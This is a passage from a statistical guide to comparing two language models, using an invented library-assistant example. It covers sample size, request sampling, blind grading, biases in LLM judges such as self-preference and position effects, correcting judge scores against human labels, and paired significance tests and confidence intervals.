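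Testers can also set an upper limit for the disagreement rate in advance and calculate the detectable gap from it. Zhuang and colleagues did this for four models of about 3 and 7 billion parameters, which they ran at 16 bits and at 4 bits on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest change in accuracy was 3.2 points. The smallest detectable gap was 4.0 points if the two versions of a model disagreed on 10 percent of the questions, and 2.8 points if they disagreed on 5 percent. The researchers hadn't kept the results for individual questions, so they couldn't tell which figure applied.

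### Choosing the requests

These calculations all assume that the requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. Jarmak points out that a larger sample of the wrong tasks only gives a more precise answer to the wrong question. If the library took its 100 questions from one week in exam season, another 1,000 from the same week wouldn't show how the models answer summer visitors' questions.

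The best source of requests is a record of real use. The staff could list every question from the past year, remove personal details and draw 100 at random with a computer. They shouldn't pick the questions themselves, because people tend to remember the odd and difficult ones. If no record exists, they can write down every question that arrives on randomly chosen days and hours.

A random sample can still contain an unrepresentative mix of questions. If 20 percent of all questions are legal or medical, a sample of 100 might easily contain 13 or 27 of them. *Stratified sampling* prevents this by drawing a fixed number from each category, here 20 legal or medical questions and 80 others.

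The mix of requests can matter a great deal. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) divided the MATH500 problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. A model's score varied 2.87 times as much from one test to the next when each test consisted of all the problems from 12 of the groups as when every test had the same mix.

Some categories are important enough to sample above their natural share. If a wrong answer to a medical question could do serious harm, the staff might draw 50 such questions to measure more precisely how well the models answer them. They then have to weight the results when they calculate the overall pass rate, so that legal and medical questions count for 20 percent again.

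### Near-duplicates

Suppose the staff have only 20 real questions and write five wordings of each to reach 100. A model that knows the answer to "When do you close on Saturday?" will probably also pass "How late are you open on Saturdays?", so the extra wordings add little information. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of requests from each source and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (no more alike than results from different sources) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of requests by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With five wordings per source and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 100 requests give about as much precision as 33 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 5.0 to 8.7 points.

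In practice, correlations range from almost 0 to almost 1. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a school problem from one template. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The correlation between variants was about 0.74.

The correlation between programming tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified was only about 0.04. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.90. Its thousands of questions therefore give only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the correct margin of error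 is 7.5 points, rather than the 1.2 points calculated by treating every question as independent.

These correlations describe the scores of single models. The gap between two models may be less affected, because pairing removes difficulty that both models share. The staff can check by calculating the correlation from the gaps on each request.

Similar questions aren't always a problem. If a tenth of all visitors ask about opening hours, a random sample of 100 questions from the log should contain about ten such questions. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the problem depends on how the tester drew the sample, not on similarity alone. Ten opening-hours questions that came up independently count as ten draws from the population of visitors' questions, while ten wordings that a librarian made from one question count as one.

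*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found clusters of similar prompts in every benchmark it examined, so a tester who borrows requests from a public benchmark should look for shared templates, passages or topics. If a test can include only 100 requests, taking one from each of 100 sources is better than taking ten from each of ten.

### A small pilot

The formulas need variances that the staff don't yet know. A *pilot*, a small trial run before the real experiment, can provide rough estimates of them. The library has set aside 20 questions for trial runs. Each model answers all of them three times under the final system prompt and settings, which gives 120 outputs to grade.

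To estimate the output variance, the staff calculate p, the share of a model's three outputs that passed, for each request. They then multiply p(1 − p) by 3/2, which is K/(K − 1) with K = 3 and corrects for having only three outputs. The result is 0 if all three outputs passed or all three failed, and 1/3 otherwise. Suppose each model has mixed results on 5 of the 20 requests. Each model's average is then 5/20 × 1/3, or 0.083, and the two averages add up to an output variance of about 0.17.

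For the request variance, the staff subtract B's share from A's on each request and calculate the variance of the 20 differences. Suppose it is 0.136. This includes a third of the output variance, because averaging three outputs doesn't remove all the randomness. Subtracting 0.17/3 leaves a request variance of about 0.08. Wang found that without this correction, the request variance on MATH500 was off by about 70 percent with five outputs per question, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

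A pilot with one output per request can't separate the two variances, but it still gives the disagreement rate, which is enough to plan an experiment that also uses one output per request.

With only 20 requests, these figures are very uncertain. If the models disagree on 5 of them, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be from 9 to 49 percent. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on about 50 problems gave only a rough idea of how much repetition would help. Qiu recommends including at least 15 different sources in a pilot, since smaller pilots gave much less reliable predictions. Jarmak advises adding a margin to the calculated sample size. For example, if the staff plan for a disagreement rate of 35 percent instead of 26, they need about 420 requests instead of 311. They can also compare the pilot's variance with the one from Wang's rule of thumb and plan with the larger.

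The pilot shouldn't be used to choose the size of the gap to plan for, because its estimate of the gap is even less reliable. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) planned its sample from a pilot of 42 pairs of outputs, from seven models on only six tasks, and used the pilot's average gain, 0.119, as the effect to detect. Even if all 42 pairs had been independent, the true gain could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.21.

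That calculation also counted pairs instead of tasks, so repeats of one task counted as new tasks. The full study ran each task 13 times. Depending on the model and the measure, those 13 runs gave as much information as one to about five independent runs.

If the library can't collect 420 questions, the staff can keep their 100 and run each model five times on each question, which lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 14 points to 9.5. If they stay with one output per question, they should state the 14-point detectable gap in the plan next to the sample size.

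## Grading blind and checking the grader

The grader can affect the result of a comparison as much as the models do. The gap between two models looks smaller than it is if the grader makes the same mistakes with both, and a gap can appear where there is none if its mistakes differ between them.

### Choosing a kind of score

An *automatic check* is a short program that tests an output for something it can measure exactly, such as the number of sentences. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models to summarize 200 news articles at a tenth of their length, and checked the drafts with a word counter. GPT-OSS-120B came within 10 percent of the target length in 60 percent of its drafts, and GLM-4.5-Air in only 7 percent.

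Grading programs can mistake an odd format for a bad answer. A program that counts a new sentence after every period and space finds three sentences in "Dr. Lee is here until 5 p.m. today." Programs can also mark an answer wrong because it breaks off before the expected letter, as may have happened to Phi-3 Mini in Hariprasad's clinical test. In Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counting such answers to one faulty prompt as wrong would have raised the share of variance in a multiple-choice score that came from the prompts from about 3 percent to 70 percent.

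A *rubric score* is a rating against written criteria, given by a person or by an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores outputs. The simplest rubric, pass or fail, gives each model a pass rate, so the staff also learn whether either model is good enough to install. Longer scales can record more detail, but some graders use only a few of the available scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate items from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Two of the models put at least 81 percent of their ratings for each criterion on two neighboring scores.

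A *preference* is a choice between two outputs to the same request. It can separate two answers that would both pass, but it doesn't show whether either one is acceptable, and it depends on the order in which the grader sees them. (Turning preferences into a ranking also needs its own analysis.)

Messing compared ratings with preferences on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. A single LLM judge agreed with the human vote 67.0 percent of the time when it rated each answer from 1 to 5, and 68.3 percent when it chose between them. Averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement to 72.5 percent for ratings and 69.6 percent for preferences. Ratings gained more from averaging, but neither format was clearly better.

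Pass or fail is the natural choice for the library. A program counts the sentences, and a person checks every output it flags as too long. A grader then compares each output with the reference answer the staff looked up, and marks separately whether a legal or medical question went to a librarian.

If a person can grade a pair of outputs, one from each model, in a minute, the 200 outputs of the main comparison will take under two hours. The 1,400 outputs of the crossed design would take about twelve hours, which makes an LLM judge tempting.

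### The blinding procedure

In *blind grading*, the grader scores outputs without knowing which model or system prompt produced them. Someone who won't do any grading should prepare the outputs in this order.

1. Give every output its own random code. Codes such as "Model 1" and "Model 2" aren't enough, because the grader would soon form an opinion of each. The key, a separate file, records the request, model and system prompt behind each code.
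2. Remove anything that identifies the model, such as "I am Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud," along with stray template markers and reasoning that visitors wouldn't see. Replace names with the same neutral words for both models. Run the automatic checks on the original text first and keep an unedited copy. If naming its maker would be a fault in a library assistant, record it before removing the name.
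3. Hide the system prompt. A grader who checks correctness needs only the request, the output and the reference answer. (In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of refusals, the judge saw only the outputs.) A grader who scores obedience needs the rules, but not the prompt itself. One neutral list of the library's rules works for both the short and the long prompts.
4. Shuffle the outputs. If the grader gets stricter after lunch, the change then affects both models about equally. An LLM judge should start a new conversation for each output, so that earlier answers can't influence later scores.
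5. If the grader is choosing between two outputs, show each pair twice, once in each order. With human graders, leave some time between the two showings.
6. Keep the key closed until every score is final. That includes the doubtful cases and any decision to exclude an output.

### Style and length still show

Removing names doesn't make outputs anonymous. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a program to recognize which model had written a text. The program remained highly accurate when the prompts fixed the length and format, lost very little accuracy when the researchers shuffled the words, and still beat chance when it was given only a summary. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) puts the program's accuracy at 97.1 percent for five chat models.

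A librarian who reads 200 answers won't be as good at telling which model wrote each one as a program trained on a large number of answers. But if one of the two models opens its answers with "Great question!", the librarian can tell the two sets apart without knowing either model's name, and may come to prefer one.

Style can also give a model an advantage even when the judge doesn't recognize the model. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, four LLM judges compared first drafts of the summaries. The longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the models revised their summaries to nearly the same length, the longer one's share fell to 57 percent. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can contain more facts.

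The library shouldn't ask for revisions, because visitors will see the first draft. The staff can instead check whether the gap between the models remains among pairs of similar length. Differences in formatting are easier to handle. If the library's screen shows plain text, the staff should convert both models' outputs to plain text before grading.

### Judges that favor their own outputs

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) tested whether LLM judges favor their own answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same text, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes good answers.

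All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge's win rate for its own answers can hide this gap. Qwen ranked its own answer higher in only 18.8 percent of head-to-head comparisons, but the other judges placed its answers even lower.

The advantage didn't depend on the judges knowing who wrote each answer. When the researchers repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with every author named, the advantage fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either, since the advantage was 1.26 positions without them. The judges must have responded to something in the answers, perhaps the style or the choice of evidence. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so the study shows how far the judges differ from one another,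 but not from experts.

Chae and colleagues removed style altogether by having each of ten models pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the selections. With no labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded the two judges that barely used the scale.

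They then added labels to selections that a judge had rated about equally. Labeling a selection "your own" instead of another language model's raised its rating by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, whether or not the label was true. On research proposals, the same labels raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility ratings.

These results are consistent if judges favor familiar text and separately respond to being told that they wrote a text. Giving a model's name may not have the second effect because a judge doesn't necessarily connect the name with itself. The library should never tell a judge that an output is its own, and neither A nor B should be the judge.

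The direction of the bias also varies between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of responses that two other language models had scored as equally good. Each model judged each pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed. They measured how often it chose its own response both times, and subtracted how often it chose a given response from another source both times. Eight models favored their own responses and nine favored others.

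Among the small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B favored its own responses by 18 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B favored other models' responses by 6. Llama 3.2 3B scored almost zero, but only because it rarely chose the same response when the order was swapped. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can look fair, so the researchers also tested each judge on pairs with an obvious winner and required it to choose correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

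Asking judges to compare responses on five criteria separately, then taking the majority verdict, reduced the bias among the strongly biased models by an average of 31.5 percent, leaving more than two-thirds of it.

### Judges from the same family

A judge may also favor other models from its own developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied this with four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families on 194 requests, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge scored its own outputs.

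To measure favoritism, the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family's responses with the other three judges' average support for the same responses. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7 percent of the available support, and the other judges gave them 42.1 percent on average, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 3.4 for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families mixes favoritism with quality. By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all, but Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

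Adding blind human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the family effect. Familiarity seems to explain part of it, because judges assigned higher probabilities to the words of responses from their own family. Including these probabilities in the analysis shrank the effect by 61 percent, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

A lift of this size matters to a library that would change its decision over a gap of 8 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures preferences and the other pass rates, but the library can take the simplest precaution at no extra cost by choosing a judge that isn't related to A or B. If the staff use several judges, no more of them should come from A's family than from B's. In the study, a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the two candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in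 18.5 percent of comparisons.

### The order of two outputs

Many verdicts change when the two outputs swap places. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, each judge had to name a winner, and swapping the summaries changed the verdict in 24 percent of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judges favored whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias.

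Some verdict changes are random. Suppose a judge picks a given output with probability p in either order. Its two verdicts then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. Awuni and colleagues use this limit to detect judges influenced by position. Their Gemma judge changed its verdict in 78.8 percent of pairs, which random variation alone can't produce. If position had been the only influence, the judge would have chosen the first response about 88 percent of the time.

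Showing the grader both orders cancels this bias if the staff count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. But ties throw away information, and similar models produce many of them.

Letting the judge answer "equal" didn't reliably make its verdicts more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added that option to the simple choice between two summaries, consistency fell in six of eight combinations. Verdicts were more consistent when the judge also analyzed each criterion in writing before deciding. Together, the two changes reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44 to 65 percent compared with judging each criterion without either change. Even then, the same summary won in both orders in only 9 to 29 percent of comparisons, and in at least half, the judge called the summaries equal both times. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether those ties were right.

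A and B are close in size and perhaps in quality, so the library should expect the same. Preferences would be useful as a second check on requests that both models pass, but they would make a poor main score.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the scores. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took a set of judge instructions and wrote four new versions of each. Human reviewers agreed that the versions described much the same task. Five LLM judges then scored the same outputs with all of them.

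The researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the models were given the same instructions repeatedly, kappa was 0.89, but it averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. Ten human annotators who worked with the same five wordings were much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.80.

Rewording could also change which model won. With one judge and four models under test, the models' positions changed in 43.3 percent of comparisons between wordings on SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions. GPT-4o ranked from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to last. On one set of dialogues, the order never changed. Each ranking rested on only 100 examples, so if the models were nearly tied, a few changed verdicts would have been enough to reorder them. The result doesn't show that rewording can overturn a large lead.

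No wording was best everywhere, so the staff can't rely on finding the right one. Averaging over all five wordings raised the judge's correlation with human scores on the three datasets that had them, from 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the original wording to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. The researchers didn't test whether asking five times with one wording would have helped as much.

The library can write three wordings of the judge's instructions, try them on the 20 trial questions and finalize them before the real run. Each output's score is then the majority verdict across the three wordings.

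### Error that more requests don't remove

Suppose the staff use one judge, and a different but equally reasonable judge would have scored the models differently. More requests would make the result more precise for that judge without making the choice of judge any less arbitrary. Messing calls his framework for this problem *total evaluation error*. It treats the judge and the wording of the prompt as sources of uncertainty, just like the choice of requests. In a simplified form, with N requests and M judges:

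variance of the average score = request part / N + judge part / M + request-by-judge part / (N × M)

The request-by-judge part covers cases where judges disagree about particular outputs. Only the middle term doesn't contain N, so adding requests doesn't change it.

Messing had three LLM judges score 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and estimated how much each source of variation contributed to the variance of the average score. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent, disagreement about particular responses for 16.7 percent, and differences in how judges reacted to the prompt wording for 12.4 percent. The wording on its own accounted for less than half a percent.

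He then projected the standard error under other designs. Using three judges with three prompts each, instead of one judge with one prompt, would reduce it by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five prompts and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

Ignoring the uncertainty from the choice of judge makes a large study look more certain than it is. In a simulation with the Chatbot Arena matches, Messing calculated ordinary 95 percent margins of error from a single judge and prompt. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average across all the judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time.

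The 43.8 percent figure should be interpreted carefully in a comparison of two models. A judge that is equally strict with A and B lowers both pass rates, and much of that effect cancels when the staff subtract one rate from the other. But a judge that is stricter with A than with B biases the comparison, and Messing notes that his framework doesn't yet separate out this interaction between judge and model.

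Suppose that equally suitable judges would give gaps between A and B that vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. (This figure is invented, and the other standard errors come from the library's invented variances.)

| Requests | Judges | Standard error without judge choice | Standard error with judge choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points |
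| 1,000 | 3 | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |

With 100 requests, the choice of judge matters much less than the choice of requests, but with 1,000 it matters more. At that point, adding two judges helps more than adding another 1,000 requests.

Averaging only removes errors that the judges don't share. Three judges that all favor a confident tone will still pass the same wrong answers. Awuni and colleagues cite work by Kohli showing that shared errors make a panel less diverse than it looks. The staff have to compare the judges' grades with human grades to find these errors.

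### Checking a judge against people

The staff draw 40 of the 100 requests at random and take both models' outputs, which gives 80 to grade. Two people grade them separately, blind and without seeing the judge's scores, and then resolve their disagreements.

The graders' agreement before they discuss their verdicts shows how clear the standard is. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, two annotators gave the same verdict on only 66.5 percent of 400 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. The study had excluded a third annotator, under rules fixed in advance, whose kappa with the other two was below 0.2. If the library's own graders disagree this often, the staff should rewrite the scoring rule before concluding that the judge is at fault.

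The sample has to be random, because checking the difficult outputs first gives a misleading picture of the judge's usual accuracy. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked one automatic scorer on two samples. The scorer's F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.669 on a sample with extra difficult cases and 0.916 on a balanced sample.

Suppose the library's check gives these invented results.

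| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs, according to people | 20 | 20 |
| Good outputs that the judge passed | 18 | 18 |
| Bad outputs, according to people | 20 | 20 |
| Bad outputs that the judge passed | 6 | 4 |

The judge agrees with people on 66 of the 80 outputs, or 82.5 percent. Some of that would happen by luck. People passed half the outputs, so a judge that guessed would agree with them half the time. Kappa removes this part:

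kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.825 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.65

The judge's kappa of 0.65, which many researchers would accept, combines both models and both kinds of mistake in one number, so the staff also need two rates for each model. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, which is 90 percent for both models. *Specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails, which is 70 percent for A and 80 percent for B, so the judge wrongly passes 30 percent of A's bad outputs and 20 percent of B's.

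### How the judge's mistakes change the gap

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the pass rate that a judge will report:

reported pass rate = good share × sensitivity + bad share × (1 − specificity)

A judge with the same error rates for both models shrinks the measured gap between them, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Suppose the judge has 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, and 60 percent of A's outputs and 50 percent of B's are good. The judge would mark 66 percent of A's outputs and 60 percent of B's as good, reducing the 10-point gap to 6. The better model stays ahead, but the smaller gap is harder to detect. The number of requests needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the library would need about 2.8 times as many.

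Unequal error rates are more dangerous. Suppose half of each model's outputs are good and the judge makes the mistakes shown in the table above.

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 percent

B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55 percent

The models are equally good, but A leads by 5 points because the judge accepts more of A's bad answers. Perhaps those answers sound more confident. Collecting more requests would only make the false lead more convincing, since with 1,000 requests it would be more than three standard errors from zero.

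Crayton found a distortion like this in a real comparison, though of follow-up prompts rather than models. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that didn't exist, and a scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims about them. The scorer looked reliable overall, with an F1 of 0.916. But on 300 matched cases, its labels showed 9.3 points more unsupported claims after a follow-up expressing certainty than after a neutral one, while the reference grader's labels showed only 2.3 points more, which could easily be chance. The reference grader was another language model, so the 7-point difference shows that their disagreement varies with the prompt, but doesn't prove which was right.

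The same thing could happen with the library's short and long system prompts. If the staff want to use a judge to measure the interaction between model and prompt, they have to check the judge on outputs from all four combinations.

### Correcting the scores

If the staff knew the judge's error rates exactly, they could reverse the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from outputs that both people and the judge have labeled. The correction is then:

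good share = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With each model's own rates, the correction gives the right share for both models, since (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 both equal 50 percent. Using one pair of rates for both models would save work, but here it widens the false gap from 5 points to nearly 8. With the average specificity of 75 percent, A's corrected share is 53.8 percent and B's is 46.2 percent.

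Fiedler found that shared rates can fail like this in practice. Two LLM judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, barely better than guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. For the other judge, which came from the Gemma family, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler used one model's rates to correct both, one comparison gave the wrong winner with high confidence. In mathematics the judges' error rates for the two models were much closer, and the corrections worked better.

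Separate rates avoid this problem but need many human labels. The library's check found 6 false passes out of 20 for A and 4 out of 20 for B, a difference that could easily be luck. Crayton calculates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference in false passes at about this level requires 292 bad outputs on each side. When he corrected another of his comparisons using 48 labeled answers per prompt, he got a difference of 3.2 points with a margin from −14.6 to +19.7, which was too wide to use.

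*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the gap in the judge's grades without estimating error rates. The staff take that gap on all the requests and subtract the amount by which it exceeds the gap in people's grades on the labeled ones. Suppose A leads by 6 points in the judge's grades on all 100 requests. On the 40 labeled requests, A leads by 5 points in the judge's grades but has no lead in people's grades, so the corrected lead is 1 point.

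In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method gave reliable margins of error even with poor judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that its advantage over reversing the formula is greatest when the judge is close to guessing. For small studies, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, software that builds the correction into standard tests. On four real collections of judge scores, the corrected tests kept false alarms near the intended rate.

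No method gives a very precise estimate from a few labels and a mediocre judge. With the error rates in the library's check, and if the judge's mistakes on the two models are unrelated, the amount subtracted has a standard error of about 9 points. If people instead grade both models' answers to all 100 requests, the whole gap between the models has a standard error of only 5 points, and the grading takes less than two hours.

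The staff should therefore grade the main comparison themselves. For the other 1,200 outputs of the crossed design, they can use a judge from an unrelated family and label a random sample from each model under each type of prompt. If the judge makes clearly different mistakes with A and B, they shouldn't use its scores to choose between them.

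## Analysing the scores

The staff have now graded both models' outputs under the short prompt. A passed 62 of the 100 requests and B passed 54. Both models answered the same requests, so the staff can sort the requests into four groups. (All the library's figures are still invented.)

| | B passed | B failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passed | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| A failed | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

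On 74 requests, the models had the same result. A's 8-point lead comes entirely from the other 26.

### The gap and its margin of error

The staff first give each request a difference score of +1 if only A passed, −1 if only B passed, and 0 otherwise. The average of the 100 scores is 0.08, which is the 8-point gap.

The variance of these scores is 0.2536, the figure that the staff used to plan the sample size. Dividing it by 100 requests and taking the square root gives the standard error. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) does the same calculation in one step, directly from the counts:

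standard error = √[(17 + 9) − (17 − 9)² / 100] / 100 = 0.050, or 5.0 points

A *95 percent confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured gap. Here that is 8 ± 9.9, or about −2 to +18 points. If the staff repeated the study many times with new requests, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap. This interval includes zero, so the scores are compatible with anything from a very small lead for B to a large lead for A.

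If the staff had kept only the two pass rates, they would have to treat the rates as coming from separate sets of requests. The two variances add up to 0.484, so the standard error would be √(0.484 / 100), or 7.0 points, and the interval would run from about −6 to +22 points.

The paired standard error is 72 percent of the unpaired one. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* compared models before and after extra training, also on 100 shared questions, and its paired standard errors were 18 to 91 percent of the unpaired ones. The benefit of pairing depends on how often the two models pass and fail the same requests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired analysis would typically need 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

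### McNemar's test

*McNemar's test* uses only the 26 requests on which the models disagreed. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favor one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The *p-value* is the chance that 26 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 9, in either direction, which is 0.17. By the usual convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so A's lead isn't significant. With 26 disagreements, a significant lead would require a split of at least 19 to 7, a gap of 12 points.

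The p-value measures how often equally good models would produce a gap at least this large. It isn't the probability that the models are equally good, and a high value doesn't show that they are.

The exact test described here is stricter than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version of the test gives a false finding in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test is meant to have a false-finding rate of up to 5 percent but averaged 2 percent, so it also misses real differences more often. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. Its false-finding rate never exceeded 5 percent in any scenario. For the library, it gives 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12.

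Software doesn't always follow this advice. Chandrahas's evalci uses the exact test for fewer than 25 disagreements, and otherwise a "continuity-corrected" approximation that Fagerland and colleagues also advise against. The choice can matter even with a large sample. Kotawala describes a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, for which a standard approximation gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054. The staff should name the version of the test in their plan and report the interval, since "−2 to +18" is far more informative than "not significant".

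A *Bayesian* analysis gives the probability that A is better, which is what most people want to know. It combines the data with a *prior*, an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. If the staff assume every split of the disagreements was equally plausible, the probability that A is ahead is about 94 percent. This sounds much more encouraging than p = 0.17, but it counts any lead, however small. The prior also treats huge differences as just as likely as tiny ones. The staff chose two models of similar size, so they have reason to expect a small difference, and a prior that reflects this would lower the probability.

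### Intervals for small samples

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this interval works with few scores. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100 percent, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals missed the true rate 7.5 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

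The formula is unreliable mostly when the pass rate is near 0 or 100 percent, because it estimates the standard error from the observed pass rate. If A correctly refers all 20 legal and medical questions to a librarian, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that A will never fail. If A refers 19 of the 20, the interval runs from 85 to 105 percent.

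The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. It contains every possible true pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed rate. For a pass rate p on N requests, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z²/2N ± z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

Suppose a model passes 30 of 50 requests, so p is 0.6. The numerator is then 0.638 ± 0.141. Dividing by 1.077 gives 0.593 ± 0.131, or 46 to 72 percent.

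| Passes | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 74% | 46% to 72% |
| 62 of 100 | 52% to 72% | 52% to 71% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The staff calculate the Bayesian interval as the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + fails. To the nearest percentage point, it matches the Wilson interval in all four rows. The free SciPy library calculates both.

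The choice of interval matters for small groups, such as the 20 legal and medical questions, and for models that pass almost everything. It makes little difference to A's overall pass rate.

Newcombe's interval, one small-sample method for the gap between two models, combines their Wilson intervals and allows for the correlation between their results. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports it alongside the exact McNemar test for the same questions under two prompts. For the library, Newcombe's interval is also about −2 to +18.

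Advice on other methods conflicts. A popular one is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results and records how much the gap varies. evalci attaches a bootstrap interval to every paired comparison, but Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals unreliable in small samples, as did *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for paired gaps, but the evalstats paper found that this method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. Its software selects a method by sample size and reports no statistics below 15 questions.

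### Repeated outputs and related requests

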